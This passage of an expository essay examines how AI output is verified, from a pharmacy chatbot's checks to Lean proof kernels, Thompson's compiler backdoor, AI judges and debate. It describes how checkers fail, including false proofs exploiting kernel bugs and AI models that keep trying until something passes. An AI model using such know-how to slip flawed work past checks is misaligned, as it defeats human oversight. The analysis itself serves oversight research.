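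The second check will probably catch less than the 80 per cent of remaining errors that the calculation also assumed, because those errors are likely to be the difficult ones and AI models often make the same mistakes. Suppose that 10 answers in 100 are wrong, and that one of the 10 contains an error that every checker misses because they all rely on the same old leaflet. Each check catches eight-ninths of the other errors that reach it. The first check still catches 8 of the 10 wrong answers, so a test of that check alone would again give a catch rate of 0.8. But the second check now saves £8.89 instead of £16, and a third would save about £1. However many such checks the pharmacy adds, 1 answer in 100 will still be wrong, at an average cost of £10 per answer.

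Changing the kind of check would work better. Comparing the leaflets with the regulator's database might catch 80 per cent of the errors that the other checks can't detect. It would cost £5 per answer and save £8, so it would be worth paying for.

The pharmacy needs values for *p* and *d*, but rough figures are often good enough. With the other numbers in the first example unchanged, two checks are best for any *p* between about 3 and 16 per cent. If the catch rate were really 0.7, a third check would save £6.30, so stopping after two would waste only £1.30 per answer.

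An error that affects the whole test is more serious. Because the students marked answers against the leaflets, an answer that repeats an outdated leaflet doesn't count towards *p*, and approving it doesn't lower the judge's *d*. If 5 answers in 100 are like this, the pharmacy will calculate that two checks leave 4 wrong answers in 1,000 when the real number is about 54. Checking the leaflets could find the other 50, but the formula gives that check a value of zero when *p* and *d* come from the students' labels.

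## Compilers and proof checkers

The pharmacy's estimate of its own errors was wrong because the labels behind it came from the same old leaflets as the answers. A proof checker needs no labels or leaflets. It is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules of its logic. This makes it an attractive end point for a verification chain, but it is also software that a compiler had to translate into a form a computer can run. Programmers have known since the 1980s that this translation can go wrong in a way that nobody would discover by reading the program's source code.

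### What reading the source code misses

A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into machine code, which a processor runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that recognises the program that checks passwords and adds a second password that always works. Reading that program's source code does not reveal the extra password, because it exists only in the machine code.

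They could then read the compiler's source code. But programmers usually write C compilers in C, so they need an older compiler to translate the new one. Thompson's compiler also recognised its own source code, and whenever it translated that code, it put both additions into the new compiler. Once he had an altered compiler, he could delete the additions from the source code, and every compiler that people built from that source with the altered one would still contain them.

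Rebuilding the compiler and comparing the result with the original doesn't show whether it has been tampered with. An honest compiler reproduces itself from its own source code, and so does Thompson's, so a match is equally likely in either case. Its likelihood ratio is 1, like that of Roxanne's record for her fuel gauge. Someone could examine the machine code directly, but they would need a program to display it, and the compiler may have altered that program too. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they didn't entirely write themselves. Nobody writes all the code on a computer, so by that standard nobody could trust any software.

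David A. Wheeler worked out a practical test, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It requires a second compiler from a different origin:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The resulting program will have different machine code from the suspect, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source code says.
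2. Use that program to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, byte for byte, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it and the program from step 1 both behave as the source code specifies, so they should produce identical files from the same input. If the suspect contains Thompson's additions, the files will differ, because the program from step 1 does not have them.

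The second compiler can have bugs, and even hidden additions, as long as it translates this source code correctly and doesn't insert the same additions as the first. Translation also has to give the same result every time, so a compiler with no hidden additions will still fail the test if it writes the date into its output. The operating system and the comparison program have to work too. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code. If someone wrote the second password openly into the source, both files will contain it, so somebody still has to read the source to find it.

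Other programmers avoid the suspect compiler. They start with a program small enough to read byte by byte, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and continue until they can build a modern compiler. In 2023 GNU Guix, a project that distributes free software, did this with a starting program of 357 bytes, which a patient person can check by hand. But Guix still relied on the processor and on a ready-made operating system and program to run the build steps. Somebody also has to read the source code of every tool along the way, which is far longer than the starting program.

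### What a checked proof depends on

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and it is now the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, as Hales wrote in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). A person or an AI model writes a formal statement and instructions for proving it. Lean expands the instructions into a complete proof, and its kernel, a small part of the software, checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. The software that expands the instructions doesn't need to be correct, because the kernel must reject a bad proof whatever produced it.

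On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, so nobody will read it all, and confidence in it has to come from the proof checker. The check establishes the theorem only if everything in the checker's trusted base is right.

| What has to be right | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| The formal statement and its definitions | Lean checks a proof of some other theorem |
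| The axioms | A contradiction among them allows a proof of anything |
| The kernel | It accepts a step that the rules forbid |
| The compiler, the runtime (code that every Lean program uses while it runs) and the arithmetic library | The kernel's source code is correct, but the running program isn't |
| The operating system and the hardware | The computer may report a result that the kernel never reached |

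*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a paper about finite fields, lists what readers have to trust to accept its proof. The trusted base includes Lean's kernel, the axioms and the formal statement, which uses four short definitions. Two of the axioms are results that the paper cites without a formal proof. Readers also have to trust Lean's compiler and interpreter for 25 programs that do long calculations outside the kernel, but they don't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the Lean code.

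This is a large improvement over the pharmacy's chatbot. The AI model that writes a proof may be unreliable or even dishonest, but that doesn't matter once a sound kernel has accepted the proof of the right statement.

### Proving the wrong theorem

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. The mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody will manage to prove the statement, and that failure should make someone check it again.

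A mistake in a formal statement is worse when it makes the statement easier to prove. Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made such a mistake in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis's version required, in effect, that *p* + *q* − *n* = 0 instead of *p* + *q* = *n*. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the requirement for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the altered statement is true. Karazoupis then tried 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 was the correct sum only for 6. Testing the statement on 20 would have revealed the problem.

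Short statements are easy to test like this, but some statements need many definitions. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena doesn't mention anyone who claims to have carefully checked those of the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

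A successful proof is good evidence against some errors in the definitions and almost none against others. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on the list. If Axiom had defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and a sound kernel would reject every proof of it. But if the list had an extra entry, or the definition of "simple" were too narrow, the theorem would be no harder to prove and might be easier.

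### How many of OpenAI's papers had checked proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Estimates of how many had machine-checked proofs differ. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, put the number at 162 (22 per cent). According to Xena, around 45 per cent came with some Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, say 42 per cent came with a complete Lean certificate.

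These figures may count different things. Leech and colleagues give their figure of 42 per cent just after describing the 372 problems, and that share of 372 is 156. The 162 in DeMillo and Lipton's account would be 44 per cent of the problems, so they may have mistaken a count of problems for a count of papers. "Some Lean code" is also a weaker description than "a proof of the main theorem". Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, which leaves about 252. One paper is about Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

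OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean, because if 55 per cent of the papers had no code, three picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises Buzzard's conditions for relying on a Lean proof. The formal statement should match a trusted version, the code should build cleanly, the theorem proved should be exactly the intended one, and an independent kernel should accept it. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had run all these tests by mid-November, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. Running them can take some effort. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he couldn't compile the code until the company lent him a 96-core machine.

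A formal proof can also establish a theorem without supporting the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI proved in Lean that solutions can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid, but the formal proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI model that only has to produce a proof Lean accepts can replace a doubtful step in the written proof with a different argument. The formal proof still establishes the theorem, provided the formal statement is right, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof has to check that step.

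Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can resolve the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. Like Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem about trusted systems, this is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one paper with one Lean file.

### Axioms and compiled calculations

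Lean normally relies on three standard axioms, and it can list every axiom a proof uses. If an author used a placeholder for a missing step, the placeholder appears in the list.

Long calculations may run too slowly in Lean's kernel. An author can instead have Lean compile the calculation into machine code and accept the result, but this adds an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how this can fail. The security company was using GPT-5.6 to review code when it found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. This contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel had made no mistake, and the extra axiom appeared in the proof's list of axioms, which would have warned a careful reader. Lean's developers fixed the dangerous part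 within about three hours and the rest after five days.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an error that was easier to miss. In older versions of Lean, one command could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's normal check, and the usual warning didn't appear. At least three of the solutions credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI model for writing proofs, depended on this error. Lean's users have since released a separate program called comparator, which allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids compiled calculations.

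### Small kernels and second kernels

A soundness bug is a mistake that lets a proof checker accept a false theorem. The usual protection is to keep the kernel small, so people can examine it thoroughly. Lean's name comes partly from this aim. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says Lean's kernel still does too much. In systems such as HOL Light, the kernel contains a handful of basic principles, and users derive everything else. Recursive functions, for example, need a long construction outside the kernel, which Paulson compares to breaking rocks. The kernels of Lean and Rocq, a similar system, have more built in, which is convenient, but a mistake there can make the whole system inconsistent. Paulson works on a rival system, Isabelle, and admits it has had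 soundness bugs too.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him. In March, a search with an AI model found seven soundness bugs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. But on 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

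The next bug was more embarrassing. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

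De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, so it missed an invalid expression there. Nanoda did check that part, but it accepted the expression because of a gap in how it checked another kind of expression. Kiran Gopinathan isolated Lean's bug and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix one hour later. The false proof had been public for three days by then, so the hour doesn't include the time it took to find the bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report, and only an old version of nanoda accepted the proof.

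Two independent checkers should very rarely accept the same invalid proof, as long as nobody is looking for one that gets past both. An AI model that keeps trying until something passes is doing roughly that. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

On 30 July, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared carrying full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported several cases in which independent checkers had caught such errors, and by late August the record was mixed. The table combines de Moura's account with the 21 August release notes of Lean (2026).

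| Date of the fix | Fault in Lean | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | A missing check on nested definitions | Yes, but a week-old version didn't |
| By 1 August | Other programming mistakes in the kernel, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped find with a specialised AI | Yes, all of them |
| 21 August | A shortcut that made the answer depend on the order of earlier questions | Yes, in both false proofs |
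| 21 August | A test that let an ill-formed expression through | No |
| 21 August | A counter that could overflow and corrupt memory | Nanoda doesn't use the faulty code |

The last fault was in the runtime, so nobody could have found it by studying the kernel's rules. The August release also replaced an old arithmetic library that could give wrong results in rare cases.

Lean4Lean, a third kernel, shared the Collatz bug because its author had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. Colleagues of its developers believe it didn't share the August bug that nanoda missed.

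### Kernels with proofs of their own

A more ambitious remedy is to prove that the kernel is correct. Kumar and others did this for Candle, a version of HOL Light, proving its soundness down to the machine code. This partly answers Thompson, since a hidden addition in the machine code would make the theorem false. But another proof checker, HOL4, checked that theorem, and HOL4 itself depends on a compiler.

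Lean4Lean is a similar project for Lean. Mario Carneiro had already shown that Lean's logic is consistent if a strong form of ordinary set theory is, but a correct logic doesn't prevent programming mistakes in the kernel. He is now proving that the Lean4Lean kernel implements the logic. When the Collatz bug appeared, the proof didn't yet cover the type of definition involved. De Moura thinks any attempt to finish that part of the proof would have exposed the bug.

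A newer kernel called con-leche was proved consistent first. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision, as de Moura reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche never accepts a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some outside assumption of this sort unavoidable. Con-leche is still fast enough to check the whole of Lean's mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds.

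Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, a new kernel, so a bug in the official kernel could, in principle, have let through a bad proof. Having con-leche check the proof about itself would be circular. It would be better evidence if nanoda also accepted the proof.

A bug in the compiler or runtime could still make a correct kernel accept a false proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The idea resembles Wheeler's. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to recur in Rust's, so con-ron would probably reject a false proof that con-leche accepted because of such a bug. Since October 2026, users have been able to check their proofs with the official kernel and four others by running a single command.

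### Where a verified program still failed

Other software also provides evidence of what a proof of correctness leaves out. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), Gopinathan describes a weekend spent trying to break the program. He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up when it learned the code was verified, then asked Claude to look for faults. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual inputs, using 16 testing programs in parallel for about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is remarkable for a program of this kind.

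It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about and which could crash on a file that gave a false size for its contents. The other was in Lean's runtime, where a calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow. This bug affected every version of Lean up to then, and every proof about a running Lean program had depended on the runtime working correctly.

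The first bug is a problem with what people chose to prove. Even the theorem about compressing and decompressing leaves a lot open, since it would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged. The second bug is in the trusted base, and a better theorem about lean-zip wouldn't have exposed it.

### Is the regress unbroken?

DeMillo and Lipton think this confirms what they wrote with Alan Perlis in 1979. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that a formal check can't replace this process because it only changes what has to be trusted. Anyone who accepts OpenAI's checked papers has to trust the AI's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the people who wrote the kernel. Citing Thompson, they conclude that unless people can examine every link in this chain, a checked proof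 is only "a dogmatic assertion wrapped in a compiler script".

They are right that the checking ends somewhere, but their list of things to trust is too long. Nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning, since the kernel checks the resulting proof. They also cite Paulson to support their claim that nanoda missed the false Collatz proof because of "shared architectural blind spots", but Paulson says only that nanoda somehow failed to detect the error. De Moura's account shows that the two bugs were unrelated.

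The conclusion also needs the premise that trust in a source is unjustified unless somebody has checked it, which foundationalists reject. Without that premise, whether trust is justified depends on how likely each part of the trusted base is to fail, and whether a failure in one part would show up in another. DeMillo and Lipton's own alternative would do no better under their standard, because referees get tired and nobody has checked most of them. By DeMillo and Lipton's account, mathematicians took about a century to find the right definitions for Euler's formula about the faces and edges of solids.

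Their worry about shared libraries is more serious. If a false theorem got into a library that everyone uses, people could derive anything from it, and the volume of AI-written proofs gives such errors more chances to get in. Lean's developers have a good answer for today's libraries. After they repair a kernel, they can recheck the whole library in minutes, which nobody can do with a century of journals. This answer is weaker for the much larger libraries that may come next. De Moura says the current way of using outside kernels won't cope with libraries of a billion lines, which some Lean users are already proposing.

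Benjamin Friedman makes a milder objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. By the standard he takes from Descartes, he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. For most people a Lean certificate is a kind of testimony, and they can judge Lean by its record, as they would judge a pharmacist. But someone who studies the proof personally also relies on something unchecked, their own memory and reasoning, which can fail over a long argument. The Fields medalist Peter Scholze admitted to "small lingering doubts" about a difficult proof, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). A team under Johan Commelin then verified it in Lean with only minor corrections.

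Commelin's team also simplified the proof, and Scholze said Lean had helped them understand it. This counts a little against DeMillo and Lipton's further complaint that a checked proof nobody can read gives one bit of information and no understanding. They have a point about many AI-written proofs, but an unreadable proof can still establish that a theorem is true.

Their best argument is that no kernel can check whether the definitions in a formal statement mean what people think they mean, so someone has to read them, and human attention is limited. How much this matters depends on the theorem. A mathematician can read the four short definitions behind the Morgan-Mullen proof in minutes, whereas the 5,600 lines behind Axiom's classification would take a specialist weeks.

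## AI judges and the human labels behind them

Nobody can formally prove in Lean that a chatbot's advice about insulin is right, or check most other AI output that way, such as a summary of a report or comments on a student's program. Companies therefore often have an AI judge grade the output. They test the judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which they treat as ground truth, the answers that count as correct in scoring. The pharmacy tested its judge this way and found that it matched the students on 460 of 500 old answers. But a judge can agree with people nearly all the time and still miss most of the mistakes, and the comparison can't show whether the labels are right.

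### High agreement, few errors caught

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 per cent of it invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback.

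A judge with those two rates would agree with the experts about 91 per cent of the time, less often than a judge that approved everything, which would agree 92.5 per cent of the time. An approval from the first judge has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 / 0.75, or about 1.3, so it is almost worthless as evidence.

The 14 judges unanimously accepted about 58 per cent of the valid feedback and 26 per cent of the invalid feedback (a caption in the same paper puts the latter figure at about 29 per cent), so unanimous approval had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2. If their errors had been independent, 14 approvals with a ratio of 1.28 each would have had a combined ratio of about 32. A majority vote caught 19 per cent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting anything that at least four judges rejected caught 31 per cent, but Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to find out that four was the best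 threshold.

Those judges are old models, the newest from 2025. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on a different task. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, and a language model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. For each of 348 English pairs, about 20 people had already chosen the more natural sentence. On 19 pairs, no more than half of them chose the sentence labeled acceptable in the benchmark. In one of these pairs, the sentence labeled acceptable was "James is pleasant to flee from" and the one labeled unacceptable was "James is apt to flee from".

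When the AI validators had to choose between the two sentences, they agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95 per cent of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9 to 20 per cent of the labels that people rejected, while a single person found 47 per cent but raised many more false alarms. On a score that combines both kinds of error, none of the AI validators did better than one human judge. This comparison is imprecise because there were only 19 rejected labels, and the planned test against three people was inconclusive.

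The effect on the benchmark is clearer. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller language models on the English pairs and on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those the main AI filter flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference. The gap also appeared in Dutch, at 13.4 points. The filter was removing questions that people could answer and AI models couldn't, a harmful case of models sharing errors. The filtering barely changed the models' ranking, so someone who only wanted to know which model was best wouldn't have noticed the problem.

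Missed errors matter more when nobody is looking for them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a commercially used AI judge that caught about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in agents handling customers' transactions. If a judge like that reports no failures, the true failure rate could still be high.

### Judges of judges

An obvious response is to have another model check the judge. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this idea. A meta-judge takes the question, the answer and the first judge's verdict, usually with that judge's reasons, and assesses whether the verdict is sound. It may filter out bad verdicts, choose the best of several, or write its own. Testing a judge or a meta-judge is called meta-evaluation.

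Some of the results are encouraging. In one system the survey covers, several models scored each verdict and discarded those below a threshold, which improved precision by more than 15 per cent on answers that people had annotated. In another, Meta-Rewarding, a single model wrote answers, judged them, judged its own judgments, and trained on the results. Its win rate on one test rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent, though its agreement with human judgments improved less and less in later rounds. Even this model first learned to judge from answers that people had ranked.

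Both systems had to show that the extra layer helped, which at some point meant comparing it with human judgments, as with an ordinary judge. *RecurSE* (2026) relies less on outside help, since the model's training reward comes entirely from a copy of itself. But the version for grading general answers still uses a small set of human-verified examples to decide when to stop training. Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking layers of models has limited value, because the models have similar biases and meta-judging mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth.

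People can also check the judges directly, but this is slow, and the shortcuts miss some errors. For *Counsel* (2026), annotators graded the criticisms that AI judges made of other models' work. To save time, they looked only at work in which a judge had flagged at least one error. This is a sensible way to measure how often a judge's complaints are justified, but it can't reveal errors in work that no judge flagged. It would have missed a quarter of the invalid feedback in Jain's study.

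Some of the labels used to test AI judges come from other models. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that AI judges should advise and that fixed mechanical checks should decide. One of the tests behind this argument compared an AI judge's ratings of 54 code directories with reference scores. Senior engineers scored 15 of the directories, and a model scored the other 39 after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Wahi acknowledges that this is the arrangement the paper argues against, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

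The disclosure makes one of the paper's results harder to interpret. The judge matched the reference scores exactly on 80 per cent of a 15-directory subset, but on only 51.9 per cent of all 54 directories. Wahi attributes the drop to tuning the judge too closely to the subset. But those 15 were probably the ones the engineers had scored. If so, the judge matched the engineers' scores on 12 of 15 directories and the model's scores on 16 of the other 39, and some of the drop could come from the model's scores being worse than the engineers'. Engineers would have to score the other 39 to settle the question.

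### Errors in the answer keys

Benchmarks with an answer key fixed before any model is tested can still contain errors that human reviewers missed. In 2024 OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 programming problems, three for each problem, and kept 500 as a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to decide whether a solution is correct. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports a second review of 138 of the problems, which its model o3 hadn't consistently solved. Although three experts had approved each problem, at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark.

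Auditors increasingly use AI to find such errors. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of 612 medical questions by Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each question itself before rating the published key. A second reviewer then had to defend the key, and the key failed only if this reviewer rejected it too. The audit failed 125 keys because they were wrong, outdated or ambiguous, or because another answer was equally good. The auditors had chosen 552 of the questions because models disagreed about them or all got them wrong, so the result isn't an error rate for the benchmarks. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and changed the ranking only by separating two models that had been tied.

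The audit relied on AI throughout, so a model checked the answer key used to grade models. The auditors couldn't see the other models' answers, which prevented copying but not shared mistakes. On 94 questions that all twelve models got wrong according to the key, at least eight chose the same alternative answer. The auditors rejected the key's answer on 59 of these.

Even when many models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is often right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes checks on about 1,000 cybersecurity questions where at least half of the models had chosen the same answer and the key gave a different one. The key was wrong on 23.8 per cent of these questions and right on 65.4 per cent, and most of the rest were uncertain. Agreement among models is a good reason to recheck a key, but replacing all these keys with the models' answer would have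 introduced more errors than it removed.

The number of errors found also depends on who judges the labels. The HH-RLHF dataset records which of two chatbot replies people preferred. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), one AI arbitrator confirmed 191 errors in the paper's HH-RLHF test set, but at least two arbitrators supported only 118 of them, and all three supported only 38. It may not even be clear what counts as an error when the label is a preference.

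*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes a way to find suspicious answer keys without asking a model for its opinion. If stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to get a question "wrong", the key is probably at fault. Of the questions this method flagged, 81 per cent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 per cent of the others. The method ranks the models using the same answer keys, so it works only if most of the keys are right. People used early thermometers in much the same way to correct the sense of touch.

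### How a wrong label changes a pass rate

Suppose the pharmacy tries out a new chatbot, and its AI judge passes 70 per cent of the answers. Some of those passes are mistakes, and so are some of the rejections. If the pharmacy knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct for them. The judge's sensitivity is the probability that it passes a right answer, and its specificity is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. Writing θ for the true share of right answers,

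pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the corrected pass rate is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71 per cent.

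The pharmacy has to estimate the two rates from labelled answers. Suppose it uses 1,000 old answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The students marked 25 of the wrong answers as correct because they matched an outdated leaflet. The judge reads the same leaflet and passes all 25.

| Old answers | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 810 | 90 |
| Wrong, and the students marked them wrong | 15 | 60 |
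| Wrong, but the students marked them correct | 25 | 0 |

According to the labels, there are 75 wrong answers and the judge rejected 60 of them, so its specificity is 0.8. In fact there are 100 wrong answers, and its specificity is 0.6. Its estimated sensitivity rounds to 0.90 either way. With the true specificity, the corrected pass rate is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 per cent, so 40 per cent of the new chatbot's answers are wrong, rather than the 29 per cent the pharmacy believes.

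If a quarter of the new chatbot's wrong answers also match the old leaflet, the students would mark 70 per cent of its answers as correct, which is close to the figure of 71 per cent. The correction therefore gives a good estimate of what the students would say, but a customer with spoiled insulin needs an answer that is correct.

A better judge would not solve the problem either. Suppose the pharmacy adds a meta-judge that notices the outdated leaflet, rejects those 25 answers and changes nothing else. Agreement with the labels would fall from 89.5 to 87 per cent, and the pharmacy would probably conclude that the meta-judge was making things worse.

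*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a further correction for errors in the labels. It requires knowing the labelers' error rates and assumes that their errors are independent of the judge's. That assumption fails here because the students and the judge use the same leaflet and therefore make the same mistakes. Measuring the students' error rates would also require a better set of labels, which somebody would have to check.

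The correction has another weakness, even when the labels are perfect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it becomes unstable when its denominator is small. For a judge that accepts 96 per cent of valid output and catches 25 per cent of invalid output, the denominator is 0.21. An error of one percentage point in the pass rate then changes the corrected figure by almost five percentage points.

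### Giving a person a smaller question

If human labels are the end point, it would help to ask people only questions they can answer well. Nobody at the pharmacy can say offhand whether an opened vial lasts 28 days, but anybody there can say whether a table has "28" in its third row. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a way to get from the first kind of question to the second. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the version in which the debaters keep narrowing the question:

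1. One AI model gives an answer and divides its argument into steps.
2. A second model picks the step that it thinks is wrong.
3. The first model divides that step into smaller ones, and the second picks again.
4. When the remaining step is small enough, a person decides who is right about it, and that decides the whole debate.

If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the second model wins by finding one. This can save the person judging a lot of work. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and a person judges each one correctly 95 per cent of the time. They would judge all 20 correctly only 36 per cent of the time, but in a debate they need to judge only one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses mathematically how much of a debate the judge has to read, and finds that very little can be enough even for complex questions.

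This works only if the second model can find the flaw, and a long argument can hide a flaw so well that neither the model nor the person can find it. The person also has to judge the last step correctly. The 95 per cent in the example is an average over all the steps, but a model defending a wrong answer would try to steer the debate towards the steps that people find confusing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) covers a simpler arrangement in which one model tries to convince one person. Its guarantees depend explicitly on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check, and users of the method must supply both numbers.

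Recent experiments give some idea of how well people judge debates, although they used short debates about a whole claim, not the version that narrows it step by step. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. Among those who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one side instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

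Debate clearly improved people's answers, raising the number who were correct from 38 to 53 out of 92. But 57.6 per cent is not much better than tossing a coin, and the sample is too small to rule out chance. Combining people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. The comparison with a single adviser is also a little unfair, because the adviser had to argue for the false statement half the time, whereas an ordinary chatbot would normally give its best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no published case in which people using any such method had done better than people who consulted a leading model that had not been assigned an answer to defend.

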